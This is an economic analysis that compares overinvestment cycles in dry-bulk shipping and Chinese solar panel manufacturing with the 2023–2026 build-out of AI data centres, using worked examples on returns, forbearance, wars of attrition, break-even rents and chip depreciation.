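|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 | 5.3 too few |
| 50% | 7.2 | 2.8 too few |
| 25% | 10.6 | 0.6 too many |
| 10% | 16.8 | 6.8 too many |

Owners who foresee everything close the gap gradually, because ordering many ships at once makes them expensive. With 10% foresight, the industry orders too many ships, scraps too many in response, and keeps swinging above and below the right number. With no foresight, it would order 62.5 ships, and each swing would be larger than the last.

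In this version, owners would order thirty ships for a shortage of ten only if they ignored about 97% of their rivals' response, so the example above is extreme. But real delays are longer than a year, so orders can accumulate while rates are still high. Milder neglect also costs owners money, even when it doesn't create a surplus. Owners who foresee half of their rivals' response still order too few ships to fill the gap in the first year, but they overpay because they expect high earnings to last longer than they will.

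Greenwood and Hanson needed both competition neglect and over-extrapolation to fit the model to the shipping data. They also found that modest errors could produce very large swings in prices and investment.

### Large swings without mistakes

Kalouptsidi explains much of the same volatility without assuming that owners make mistakes. A ship already at sea is especially valuable during a shortage because a new one takes years to arrive.

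Suppose the owners in the earlier example order exactly ten ships between them, and everyone knows that the freight rate will return to normal in two years. Until then, an existing ship earns $8.5 million a year more than usual. Its value is

$30 million + $8.5 million/1.08 + $8.5 million/1.08² ≈ $45 million

The price rises by half and then falls back to $30 million, but someone who buys at the peak still earns exactly the 8% he requires. A buyer who expects the shortage to last five years would pay $64 million. If thirty ships arrive after two years, his ship is then worth about $15 million, because rates will be poor for the next five years. He has earned $22 million by then, so he loses $27 million, or 42% of what he paid.

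Uncertain demand can also produce a surplus even when owners order carefully. An order for ten ships may be reasonable today, but if a recession begins before they arrive, all ten may be surplus. A single glut is therefore weak evidence that owners were careless. Over several decades, however, good and bad surprises should roughly balance, and owners who judge demand correctly should earn normal returns on average.

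Kalouptsidi built a model of owners who decide when to buy new ships and when to scrap old ones. She used second-hand prices as direct evidence of what owners expected a ship to earn over its life, then recalculated prices and investment with shorter delivery delays. Holding the delay constant, instead of letting it lengthen in busy periods, lowered ship prices, and removing it lowered them further. Shortening the delay also made investment larger and more volatile. An owner who must wait three years for a ship has a reason to hold back, because the shortage may be over by then. Delay alone therefore explains high ship prices during a boom better than it explains excessive ordering.

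An earlier version, *Time to Build and Shipping Prices* (Kalouptsidi, 2011), also examines how these delays affect the customers who send cargo, and considers subsidies as a way to change building times. But neither version can establish whether buyers overpaid, because the method relies on second-hand prices being correct estimates of ships' values.

### Telling the explanations apart

High earnings coincide with high ship prices and heavy ordering under all of these explanations, so any test between them must use later returns. Greenwood and Hanson's appendix derives the effect each mistake would have on its own.

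| | No mistakes | Competition neglect only | Over-extrapolation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns after high earnings | Normal on average | Low | Low |
| Effect of heavier ordering, at the same earnings | None | Lower returns | Higher returns |
| Effect of higher earnings, at the same level of orders | None | None | Lower returns |

If ships earn the same in two years but owners order more in one of them, the model implies that the fleet was smaller and demand less unusual in the year with more orders. Owners that year had a smaller temporary surge in demand to mistake for a lasting one, which is why the last column shows "higher returns."

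A master's thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, applied similar tests to container ships. It found support for over-extrapolation but rejected competition neglect, because the link between investment and later returns was too weak to distinguish from chance. This is a reason not to assume that owners in every kind of shipping make both mistakes, although a weak result does not prove that the effect is absent.

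The evidence is weak for another explanation of low returns after a boom, that investors require less compensation for risk in good times. Moutzouris and Nomikos found no consistent sign of this, and Doshchyn found that low ship prices in recessions came before periods of low risk, not the high risk this explanation would require.

Doshchyn has a more serious objection to Greenwood and Hanson. He separated months of global recession from other months and found that ship prices and earnings reliably predicted returns only during recessions. A typical fall in ship prices during a recession was followed by an excess return about 25 percentage points higher over the next two years. Buying a ship outside a recession did not predictably lead to poor returns.

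He thinks the main pricing error is that ships become too cheap in bad times. When freight rates fall, indebted owners have to sell ships. The obvious buyers are other shipowners, who are also short of cash and cannot easily borrow, so prices fall below fundamental value. Anyone who can still afford to buy at those prices makes a large profit. Court-ordered auctions of ships rise sharply in recessions, which supports this account.

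Doshchyn's recession measure covers about 45% of the months in the sample, including some in which ship prices were very high. A boom that collapsed just after a recession officially began would therefore count as evidence about recessions. To check for this, he looked only at recession months with below-average ship prices, and the results for prices and earnings became stronger. They also held when he left out data after 2006.

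But his evidence is weakest on overbuilding. His data on orders begin only in 1996. He estimates that heavy ordering lowers returns over two years by about two-thirds as much in normal times as in recessions, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The case that ships sell too cheaply in a bust is now stronger than the case that buyers predictably overpay in a boom, and whether owners predictably order too many ships remains an open question.

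### The boom to 2008 and the long surplus

A five-year-old Panamax bulk carrier cost $14 million in 2002. Maritime Professional calculates that an investor who bought one, hired it out for ten years and then sold it would have earned 41% a year. China's industrial boom was about to raise demand for ore and coal far beyond what the existing fleet could comfortably carry. The profits attracted many new owners, including private equity and hedge funds, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Why has shipping got it so wrong*.

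At the height of the boom, a five-year-old Panamax cost $103 million in 2011 prices and could earn $27 million a year after costs. Net orders over twelve months reached 42% of the existing fleet. If ships last 25 years, owners normally need to replace only about 4% of the fleet each year, so such large orders made sense only if cargo kept growing very fast.

The Baltic Dry Index is a daily weighted average of the price of shipping raw materials (Papailias and Thomakos). It fell 94%, from 11,793 in May 2008 to 663 in early December, as the financial crisis cut demand and made it hard for traders to get credit.

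Many shipowners are private family firms, so ship prices are a better guide than share prices. Second-hand ships lost well over half their value within a year, a sharper fall than the one that defines a crash in shares. New orders almost stopped, and owners cancelled some existing ones. But they had already paid instalments on many half-built ships, and the yards kept working. Deliveries sped up and were still at record levels in 2011 and 2012. Between the start of 2008 and the start of 2013, the fleet's carrying capacity grew by roughly three-quarters.

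Chinese stimulus spending revived freight rates in late 2009 and 2010, so owners ordered more ships. Rates fell again as the new ships arrived. The Baltic Dry Index reached its lowest point, 290, in February 2016, almost eight years after its peak. Doshchyn estimates that the fleet normally adjusts enough to bring earnings back to their usual level in two or three years. This time, owners had to wait for cargo to grow and old ships to wear out, and there were fewer old ships to scrap because so much of the fleet was new.

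Defaults were also spread over many years. Britannia Bulk failed in late 2008, Korea Line in 2011, STX Pan Ocean in 2013, Genco in 2014 and Daiichi Chuo in 2015. Lenders had good reason to be patient. A creditor can ask a court to seize and auction a ship, but the direct cost is about 8% of the ship's value, according to research that Doshchyn cites. Banks and owners usually reach an agreement instead, and the owner often sells ships "voluntarily". As with the bankrupt fibre networks, a change of owner did not reduce the surplus.

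Haralambides and Thanopoulou (2014) point out that the safest time to buy has often been when second-hand ships cost little more than their scrap value. This is hard to act on because a price can fall a long way and still be well above scrap. The investment firm Oaktree bought ships after the 2008 collapse, when they already looked cheap. According to FreightWaves' *What is the shipping cycle*, it bought too early and had to wait most of a decade to cash out.

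## Solar panel factories in China: overcapacity that closes slowly

Chinese factories made 86% of the world's solar panels in 2024. Like the shipowners, the manufacturers ordered capacity during a shortage and ended up with far too much. But they are much larger than most shipping firms, and local governments and banks have helped them survive their losses.

Making a panel takes four stages. Factories refine silicon into a very pure form called polysilicon, turn that into thin wafers, make the wafers into solar cells and assemble the cells into panels. China makes over 90% of the world's supply of each of the first three products: polysilicon, wafers and cells.

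### The glut of 2011 to 2013

Chinese manufacturers borrowed heavily to expand in 2009 and 2010, and exported 90% of their output. According to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, by the American think tank CSIS, demand dropped when European governments cut solar subsidies during the eurozone crisis of 2011. The United States then imposed anti-dumping duties in 2012, and hundreds of Chinese solar firms shut down. In March 2013 Suntech, until recently the world's largest panel maker, failed to repay $541 million of bonds. Its rival LDK collapsed the same year.

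Beijing rescued the rest of the industry by setting ambitious targets for installing panels in China and agreeing minimum export prices with the European Union. The companies that had held on came to dominate the world market, which gave anyone who remembered this a reason to hold on the next time.

### Factories for 1,400 gigawatts a year

China pledged in 2020 to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2060, and local governments competed to attract solar factories with land, tax breaks and finance. Pandemic bottlenecks kept panel prices high. "It felt like demand for modules [panels] would be infinite," the energy analyst Cosimo Reis told Dialogue Earth. Two companies, Trina and JinkoSolar, planned to add 45 gigawatts (GW) of yearly panel-making capacity in 2024 alone, when the whole United States had just over 30 GW.

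The table's capacity and production figures come from Kaizuka (2026) and *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025), and its installation figures come from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). *Trends* and *Snapshot* are reports by IEA PVPS, the solar research programme of the International Energy Agency (IEA). Installations before 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in *Snapshot*, and some of the polysilicon prices from reported percentage changes.

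| Year | World panel capacity (GW a year) | Panels made (GW) | Panels installed (GW) | Polysilicon price at year end (yuan a tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | about 240 | 230,000 |
| 2023 | over 1,400 | 736 | about 460 | 65,000 |
| 2024 | 1,405 | 726 | about 600 | about 39,000 |
| 2025 | – | – | 698 | over 50,000 |

Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. Polysilicon prices recovered somewhat in 2025 but had fallen to 30,000 to 32,000 yuan a tonne by late July 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). That is about 87% below the price at the end of 2022.

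Tongwei, which makes polysilicon, cells and panels, lost 7.0 billion yuan in 2024. It forecast a loss of another 9 to 10 billion for 2025 (TaiyangNews, *Top Chinese Module Makers Expect Losses To Continue In 2025*), and it lost 6.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Six of the largest manufacturers together lost about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in those nine months, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Most did better in the third quarter than in the second. JinkoSolar's quarterly loss shrank from 1.7 billion yuan to 0.3 billion, but Trina went from roughly breaking even to losing 1.7 billion.

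### Why the factories stay open

A factory can lose money on paper while bringing in cash. *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (Lu, 2026) reports that JA Solar, another of the six, lost 3.6 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, while its operations generated 4.0 billion yuan of cash. One reason for such a gap is depreciation, an accounting charge for the ageing of factories that the company has already paid for. A company can also raise its cash flow for a while by paying suppliers later. But TCL Zhonghuan, a wafer maker, told investors that prices were around cash cost, the level at which the owner of an existing plant gains little by closing it.

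Closing a polysilicon plant is particularly unattractive because stopping and restarting heavy chemical equipment is expensive. Shu (2026), in *光伏八巨头签署“不低于成本价”倡议*, argues that this expense keeps inefficient plants open.

Local governments also dislike losing factories that provide jobs and tax revenue. Industry insiders cited by Dialogue Earth partly blamed the glut on local governments' unwillingness to eliminate capacity. Wang Bohua, of the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, urged local governments to stop unreasonable bailouts and let the market remove outdated plants.

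Banks also have a reason to wait. Suppose a bank has lent 100 million yuan against a plant that would sell for only 30 million in a glut. The bank estimates that if it extends the loan, there is a 40% chance that the market recovers and the borrower repays in full. Otherwise, it expects to get back 15 million. Extending the loan is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 15 = 49 million yuan, compared with 30 million from selling the plant now. This practice, which economists call forbearance, also lets the bank postpone reporting a loss.

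Banks seldom announce forbearance, so direct evidence of it is hard to find, but manufacturers' accounts are consistent with it. Wei (2026), in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, examined 22 companies in the main stages of production. Nineteen lost money in the first nine months of 2026, and at the end of September five had liabilities above 80% of the book value of their assets, including one at 109%. Loans from the last round of expansion are now falling due, and how fast companies leave the industry will depend largely on how many of those loans lenders renew.

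### A war of attrition

Some owners keep plants open at a cash loss because they hope a rival will close first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

Suppose two identical plants serve a market big enough for only one. While both stay open, each loses $10 million a year. If one closes for good, the other will earn $8 million a year indefinitely, which is worth $100 million at a discount rate of 8%.

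1. Staying open for another year costs an owner $10 million.
2. If the rival has a probability p of closing during that year, staying brings an expected gain of p × $100 million.
3. The two are equal when p is 10%. If the rival is more likely than that to close, the owner should stay, and if it is less likely, he should leave.
4. The rival makes the same calculation. The situation is stable when each closes with a probability of 10% a year, because neither can then do better by changing his plan.

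The chance that both plants stay open through a given year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. After five years, the chance that both are still open and losing money is 35%. On average, the contest lasts a little over five years and the two owners together lose about $100 million, as much as the survivor's prize is worth.

Now suppose that local governments or lenders cover half of each plant's losses.

| | No support | Support covers half the loss |
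|---|---|---|
| Owner's yearly loss | $10 million | $5 million |
| Yearly chance that each owner closes | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that both are open after five years | 35% | 60% |

The support reduces the owners' losses each year but roughly doubles how long the losses last. The plants' combined losses therefore also roughly double, and the backers pay half of them.

Solar companies cannot be sure how long banks and local governments will keep supporting their rivals, so a weak company may hope to outlast a strong one. If everyone knew that one owner could afford ten years of losses and another only two, the weaker one should leave the market immediately. Having many companies strengthens the incentive to wait, because one closure helps every plant that remains.

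The behaviour of polysilicon makers fits this account. In 2025 many of them backed joint production cuts to support the price. A reporter who returned to their Xinjiang plants a year later found each company acting for itself (Eastmoney, *从“抱团减产”到“自主博弈” 多晶硅行业加速“洗牌”*, 2026). But a plant that covers its running costs would stay open even if its owner had no hope of outlasting rivals, so low running costs probably explain more of the glut than the war of attrition.

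### How much of the surplus growth absorbed

Cheap panels also brought in new customers, which shrank the surplus without any factory closing. World capacity was about three times yearly installations in 2023 and 2.3 times in 2024. Had capacity stayed at its 2024 level, it would have been twice installations in 2025. Pakistan alone installed almost 16 GW that year, nearly all of it in small local systems. The world's solar panels generated more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

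Shipowners get much less of this help, because low freight rates hardly increase the amount of cargo. But falling prices explain only part of the growth in solar. Governments also supported installations, and Chinese developers rushed to connect projects before less generous electricity pricing began in June 2025.

Each further price cut also has less effect. Suppose panels make up 40% of the cost of a solar project. If their price falls by 60%, the project becomes 24% cheaper. A second 60% fall would save only another 13%, because most of the remaining cost is land, labour, wiring and grid connections. In places that already have many panels, more solar power pushes down the price of electricity at midday, when every panel is producing.

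Demand in China then fell. Developers installed 110.8 GW in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than a year earlier. This drop overstates the weakness in demand, because the rush had inflated the 2025 figure, and third-quarter installations rose by about 38%. But Kizhakedath (2026), in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*, explains that projects have become less profitable since the government replaced fixed payments for electricity with competitive auctions.

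The IEA expects the world to install 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) of solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year, about the same as the 605 GW the IEA counted for 2025 and only 43% of what the world's factories could make in 2024. If the forecast is right, demand will not grow enough to absorb the rest of the surplus by 2031, and factories will have to close.

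### Beijing's campaign against price cutting

The Chinese government calls the price war "involution", meaning competition so fierce that it defeats its own purpose. Its campaign against involution has concentrated on polysilicon, where a few companies own most of the capacity. Shu puts China's nominal polysilicon capacity at 3.4 to 3.6 million tonnes a year, of which 2.3 to 2.5 million is usable. Chinese wafer makers need only about 1.2 million tonnes in 2026.

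In mid-2025 the industry planned a fund to buy and shut about a third of its inefficient polysilicon capacity. Large producers and the industry association set it up that December with 3 billion yuan. Paying rivals to leave is a sensible way to end a war of attrition. In the two-plant example, staying open is worth nothing on average, so either owner should accept a modest payment to close, and the survivor would gain $100 million. With many producers, however, each would rather let the others pay. The fund is also small. Its capital is about what the six large manufacturers lost every month in 2026, though it could borrow more.

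The government inspected producers' energy use in 2025, cancelled a tax rebate on solar exports in April 2026 and issued mandatory energy standards in July. On 6 August eight companies with over 90% of China's usable polysilicon capacity pledged not to sell below full cost, which includes depreciation. Shu notes that none of them had stamped the pledge with its company seal and that the pledge could break competition law. Daqo, one of the eight, had narrowed its second-quarter losses largely by resuming sales below cost (Norman, *Daqo New Energy narrows Q2 losses, resumes sales below cost*, 2026). The pledge evidently did not settle the problem of below-cost sales, because the eight met again on 11 October to discuss them, along with output cuts (*Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply*, 2026).

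A minimum price is hard to sustain while plants stand idle, because their owners can bring in cash by selling at any price above running cost. If the minimum holds, it reduces the weakest producers' losses, so they have less reason to close. Polysilicon producers got only temporary relief, as prices rose during 2025 and then fell by more than 40% in the first seven months of 2026.

Prices rose again in August, and Wei credits the campaign with some of the improvement in third-quarter results. The campaign has done much less to reduce capacity. JA Solar said in August that the effects of capacity cuts had "not yet fully emerged" (Slav, 2026, *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount*). Producers were expected to make 84,000 tonnes of polysilicon in November, against demand of 90,000. At that rate, clearing the 587,000 tonnes in stock would take about eight years. The new energy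 standards, which take effect in January 2027, could provide a more lasting remedy by forcing some plants to close.

### A fast fall in shares and a slow fall in capacity

Share prices fell sharply, at least at some large companies. JinkoSolar's shares lost 68% between late 2022 and early November 2026, an average of about 45% every two years. JinkoSolar alone can't represent the whole industry, but in October the shares of several other leading manufacturers also reached their lowest prices since 2022.

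Investment in new factories has probably also fallen sharply. World panel capacity hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and by autumn 2026 factory equipment suppliers' profits were shrinking because polysilicon and wafer makers had stopped expanding. This evidence is too indirect to show whether capital spending halved within two years.

Failures have been gradual and mostly among smaller firms. CSIS counts more than 40 that went bankrupt, were sold or left the market. The largest manufacturers have survived, unlike Suntech and LDK, which failed in the first glut. The five largest have cut jobs instead, shedding over 30% of their staff in 2024.

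Idle capacity has been the slowest to correct. Three years after prices collapsed, the industry was using only about 40 to 60% of its capacity, and polysilicon plants were using about 35% of theirs.

A glut can last long after share prices fall if the companies that overbuilt have backers who can bear losses for years. This backing delays defaults, but it also keeps surplus plants competing with healthy ones, so stronger companies lose money for longer too. This matters for AI because the hyperscalers can fund losses from their other businesses. Unless demand catches up first, how long such a glut lasts depends on the backers' patience, which outsiders can rarely observe and which may run out suddenly.

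## AI data centres, 2023–2026: capacity against demand

Idle plants and collapsed prices leave little doubt that China has too many solar factories, but it is harder to tell whether there are too many AI data centres. In late 2026 Microsoft still had more customers than it could serve, but some sellers of computing power had begun to cut prices, and the largest companies planned to build even more in 2027.

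Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta do much of the building. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The yearly totals below leave out Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, and include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2023 and 2025 figures are approximate sums of the companies' reported spending.

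| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion | – |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 67% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (companies' guidance) | 78% |
| 2027 | about $1 trillion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 37% |

The companies have described their 2027 plans only in phrases such as "increase significantly". *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital spending grows from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. Steady growth between those points would be about 16% a year, which would put spending at about $890 billion in 2027 and roughly $1.4 trillion in 2030. The 2027 figure is less than Fitzgerald expects from just four companies.

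### From announcement to use

Reports of new AI capacity often mix projects at very different stages.

| Stage | What exists | Example from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or contracted | A promise to buy or lease, often with nothing built | Google's $924 billion of future purchase commitments |
| Under construction | A site where builders are at work | Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, with leases that begin in 2029 and 2028 |
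| Delivered, without power | Chips that nobody can switch on yet | About $5 billion of Nvidia equipment that Amazon expected to hold |
| Powered, without enough work | Chips that could run but lack paying users | Servers that some AI start-ups are trying to rent out |
| In use | Chips that serve customers or train models | Clusters that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google |

Companies rarely publish their capacity in this form, so outsiders cannot total each row. Google's commitments, which also cover energy and supplies, are more than four times its capital spending for 2026. Promises would make up most of a total that combined them with working data centres.

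A lack of electricity is delaying the installation of some chips that have already arrived. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) describes Amazon emails from August, first reported by Business Insider, about racks of Nvidia chips that the company receives before it can install them. Amazon expected to hold about $5 billion of these racks, with another $3 billion arriving each month. Amazon says that keeping equipment near its sites is routine, and it has not disclosed how long the racks wait. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will face a power shortfall of 32 gigawatts, or 34%, through 2028.

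The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to increase their electricity use from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Their average power use would rise from about 55 gigawatts to 108.

### What customers pay

Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double it. These figures include ordinary storage and computing as well as AI.

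AI developers' revenue is a more direct measure of demand. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies a target of a little over $60 billion.

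Annualised revenue is a loose measure. The simplest method is to multiply one month's revenue by twelve, so a company that earns $4.2 billion in a month reports $50 billion. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' future use of its products, based on recent use (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The result is neither an audited figure nor a year's actual sales.

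Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would count many dollars more than once. Suppose customers pay an AI developer $100. The developer pays a cloud company $55 for computing, and the cloud company pays a neocloud $20 for some of the capacity. Together the three firms report $175 of revenue, but the developer's customers have paid only $100.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). More than half of those expenses, over $17 billion, went on computing and infrastructure, and much of that will be counted again as revenue by cloud companies and others that rent out computing power. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX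 earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). If Google resells some of that power to its own cloud customers, the same dollar appears in both companies' accounts before any developer is involved.

Final customers' spending on AI is the developers' revenue plus what cloud companies earn from AI customers other than developers. Data-centre owners receive a different amount, because their income includes money that developers raised from investors. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter on revenue of roughly $12 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Data-centre owners get paid despite such losses only while investors are willing to cover them.

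### The break-even sum

An owner who spends C on equipment that lasts n years, and who requires a return of r, must earn a yearly charge of

C·r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This is the equal annual payment that would repay a loan of C over n years at an interest rate of r. At 10%, the payment on $100 of chips is about $23 a year if they last six years, $26 if they last five and $40 if they last three.

The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. Google puts about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking and 35% into data centres. At that split, the $50 billion would buy $32.5 billion of hardware and $17.5 billion of buildings and power equipment. The table assumes that the buildings last 20 years, that electricity costs 8 cents a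 kilowatt-hour and that the owner requires a 10% return.

| Life of the hardware | Hardware | Buildings | Electricity | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $7.5bn | $2.1bn | $0.7bn | $10.2bn |
| 5 years | $8.6bn | $2.1bn | $0.7bn | $11.3bn |
| 4 years | $10.3bn | $2.1bn | $0.7bn | $13.0bn |
| 3 years | $13.1bn | $2.1bn | $0.7bn | $15.8bn |

Staff, maintenance and idle time would raise these figures. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, so a power shortage hurts much more by delaying revenue than by raising costs.

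Huang assumed revenue of $40 billion a year per gigawatt, which would repay the investment in about 15 months. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up* that builders get that rate only from customers who commit for a few months.

| Contract | Yearly revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40bn |
| IREN, three years | over $20bn |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | $18.2–18.7bn |
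| Nscale, average, five years | $13.5bn |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7bn |

IREN's contract with Nvidia would cover the cost even if the hardware lasted only three years. Nscale's average is just enough if the hardware lasts four years. IREN's contract with Microsoft falls slightly short even if the hardware lasts six years, though IREN may have built for less than $50 billion a gigawatt.

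The gap between rents on short and long contracts also gives a rough idea of where rents may be heading. At a 10% discount rate, $18.5 billion a year for five years is worth about as much as a rent that starts at $40 billion and falls by 45% every year. Landlords may expect a smaller fall than that, since they accept less in return for certainty and some contracts date from when rents were lower. But they would have little reason to accept such low rents if they expected the shortage to last five years.

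The same method gives a rough target for the whole build-out, assuming that $600 billion of the four companies' 2026 spending goes on data centres and is divided between hardware and buildings as Google's is. Before running costs, the yearly charge on the 2026 construction is about $114 billion if the hardware lasts six years and $182 billion if it lasts three. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 and devote the same share to data centres, the yearly charge on both years' construction rises to about $270 billion with six-year hardware or $430 billion with three-year hardware.

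Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $118 billion, which must also cover their other expenses. Hyperscalers also sell AI computing to thousands of other businesses and use it to improve their own advertising and software, but they don't report how much they earn from either. So AI revenue probably has to at least double within about two years to justify the construction now planned, and grow considerably more if chips wear out quickly. This is possible, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, but such growth can stop suddenly, as it did when OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months.

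### How long a chip stays useful

Google spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that all these periods are too long, because Nvidia releases much better chips every year or two. He estimated that the largest companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

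Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, reporting an expense of $10 billion a year. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, the true cost was $20 billion a year. The company has therefore overstated its profit by $10 billion in each of those years and must write off the remaining $30 billion.

Rental prices are better evidence than accounting policies, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip when newer ones exist. Nvidia's H200 belongs to the Hopper family, which first went on sale in 2022, and competes with the newer Blackwell family's B200 and B300. In late November the H200 rented for $6.53 an hour, 72% of the B200's $9.07, according to an index of completed deals by the data company Ornn, quoted in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (Cailian Press, 2026). Customers were also renewing multi-year Hopper rentals at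 up to twice the original price, if DoNews' automatically generated summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨* (2026), is accurate.

These prices may not last. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in the same week that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX has offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

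Even a steep fall in rents would leave many owners with a profit. CFi's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯* (2026) estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months. If a B200 rents for $8.92 an hour around the clock, that implies a cost of just under $60,000. To earn 10% on that sum, the owner needs an average of about $1.54 an hour over six years or $2.69 over three, plus the cost of power and the building. An owner who collected $8.92 for the first year has already recovered the chip's cost, so a short chip life poses little risk. The risk is much greater for an owner who agreed to a low rent for five years, or whose chips will arrive after the shortage ends.

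Amazon's stored racks are losing part of their useful life before they generate any revenue. Each month that $5 billion of racks spends in a warehouse costs about $95 million in capital charges if the racks last six years, or about $170 million if they last three.

An old chip usually keeps running long after it has become a poor investment, as surplus ships and solar factories do. It uses perhaps 15 cents of electricity an hour, so renting it out at almost any price is better than switching it off. The exception is a site that cannot get more power, where new chips can be added only by removing old ones. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre earns $1 billion a year after running costs from old chips and could earn $2.5 billion from new ones. The new chips would cost $3.25 billion, or about $750 million a year over six years. The owner should replace the old chips while they still work, because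 the yearly surplus would rise from $1 billion to $1.75 billion. A power shortage can therefore shorten the life of installed chips as well as delay new ones.

A three-year useful life for AI chips looks too pessimistic on the evidence of 2026. But that evidence comes from a shortage, when old equipment is worth most, as owners of second-hand ships found before 2008. Nobody has yet seen what Hopper chips earn when Blackwell chips are plentiful.

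### Signs of shortage and signs of surplus

In October, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." The company had spent less than it forecast that quarter because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Microsoft, as a seller, has an interest in reporting strong demand, but buyers' behaviour supports Hood's claim. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss partly to $5 billion of short-term agreements for computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. It probably would not have paid the extra if suitable capacity had been idle.

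Rents also suggest that AI chips were scarce for most of the autumn. Ornn's rental price for a B200 chip rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December. SemiAnalysis reports a smaller increase, from $5.52 to $6.62. Memory chips are scarce too, and the International Energy Agency expects the specialised memory used in AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027.

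Better models increase demand because customers give them longer and more valuable tasks. They also shift demand from one developer to another. Insiders blame OpenAI's flat revenue partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, while Google's latest model has been gaining users, so a bad autumn for OpenAI does not necessarily mean that people are using less AI. Data centres can still be left without a tenant if the developer that promised to rent them loses customers.

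Order backlogs are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because they depend on customers being able to pay. Oracle had $553 billion of contracted future revenue by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*, but OpenAI is the main tenant of its largest project. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than its current annual revenue. Another $378 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Its suppliers can count all of this as future demand, but Anthropic can pay only if its own customers spend far more than they do now or investors make up the difference.

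The argument that there is surplus capacity starts with prices that don't cover costs. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and Meta says its Muse models need to become much cheaper to run before they can make a profit. Some customers would buy less if they had to pay the full cost, but it is hard to say how many, because much of OpenAI's spending goes on developing future models rather than serving today's users. Anthropic came within $1.3 billion of breaking even in the first nine months of 2026, so its growth does not depend on large subsidies.

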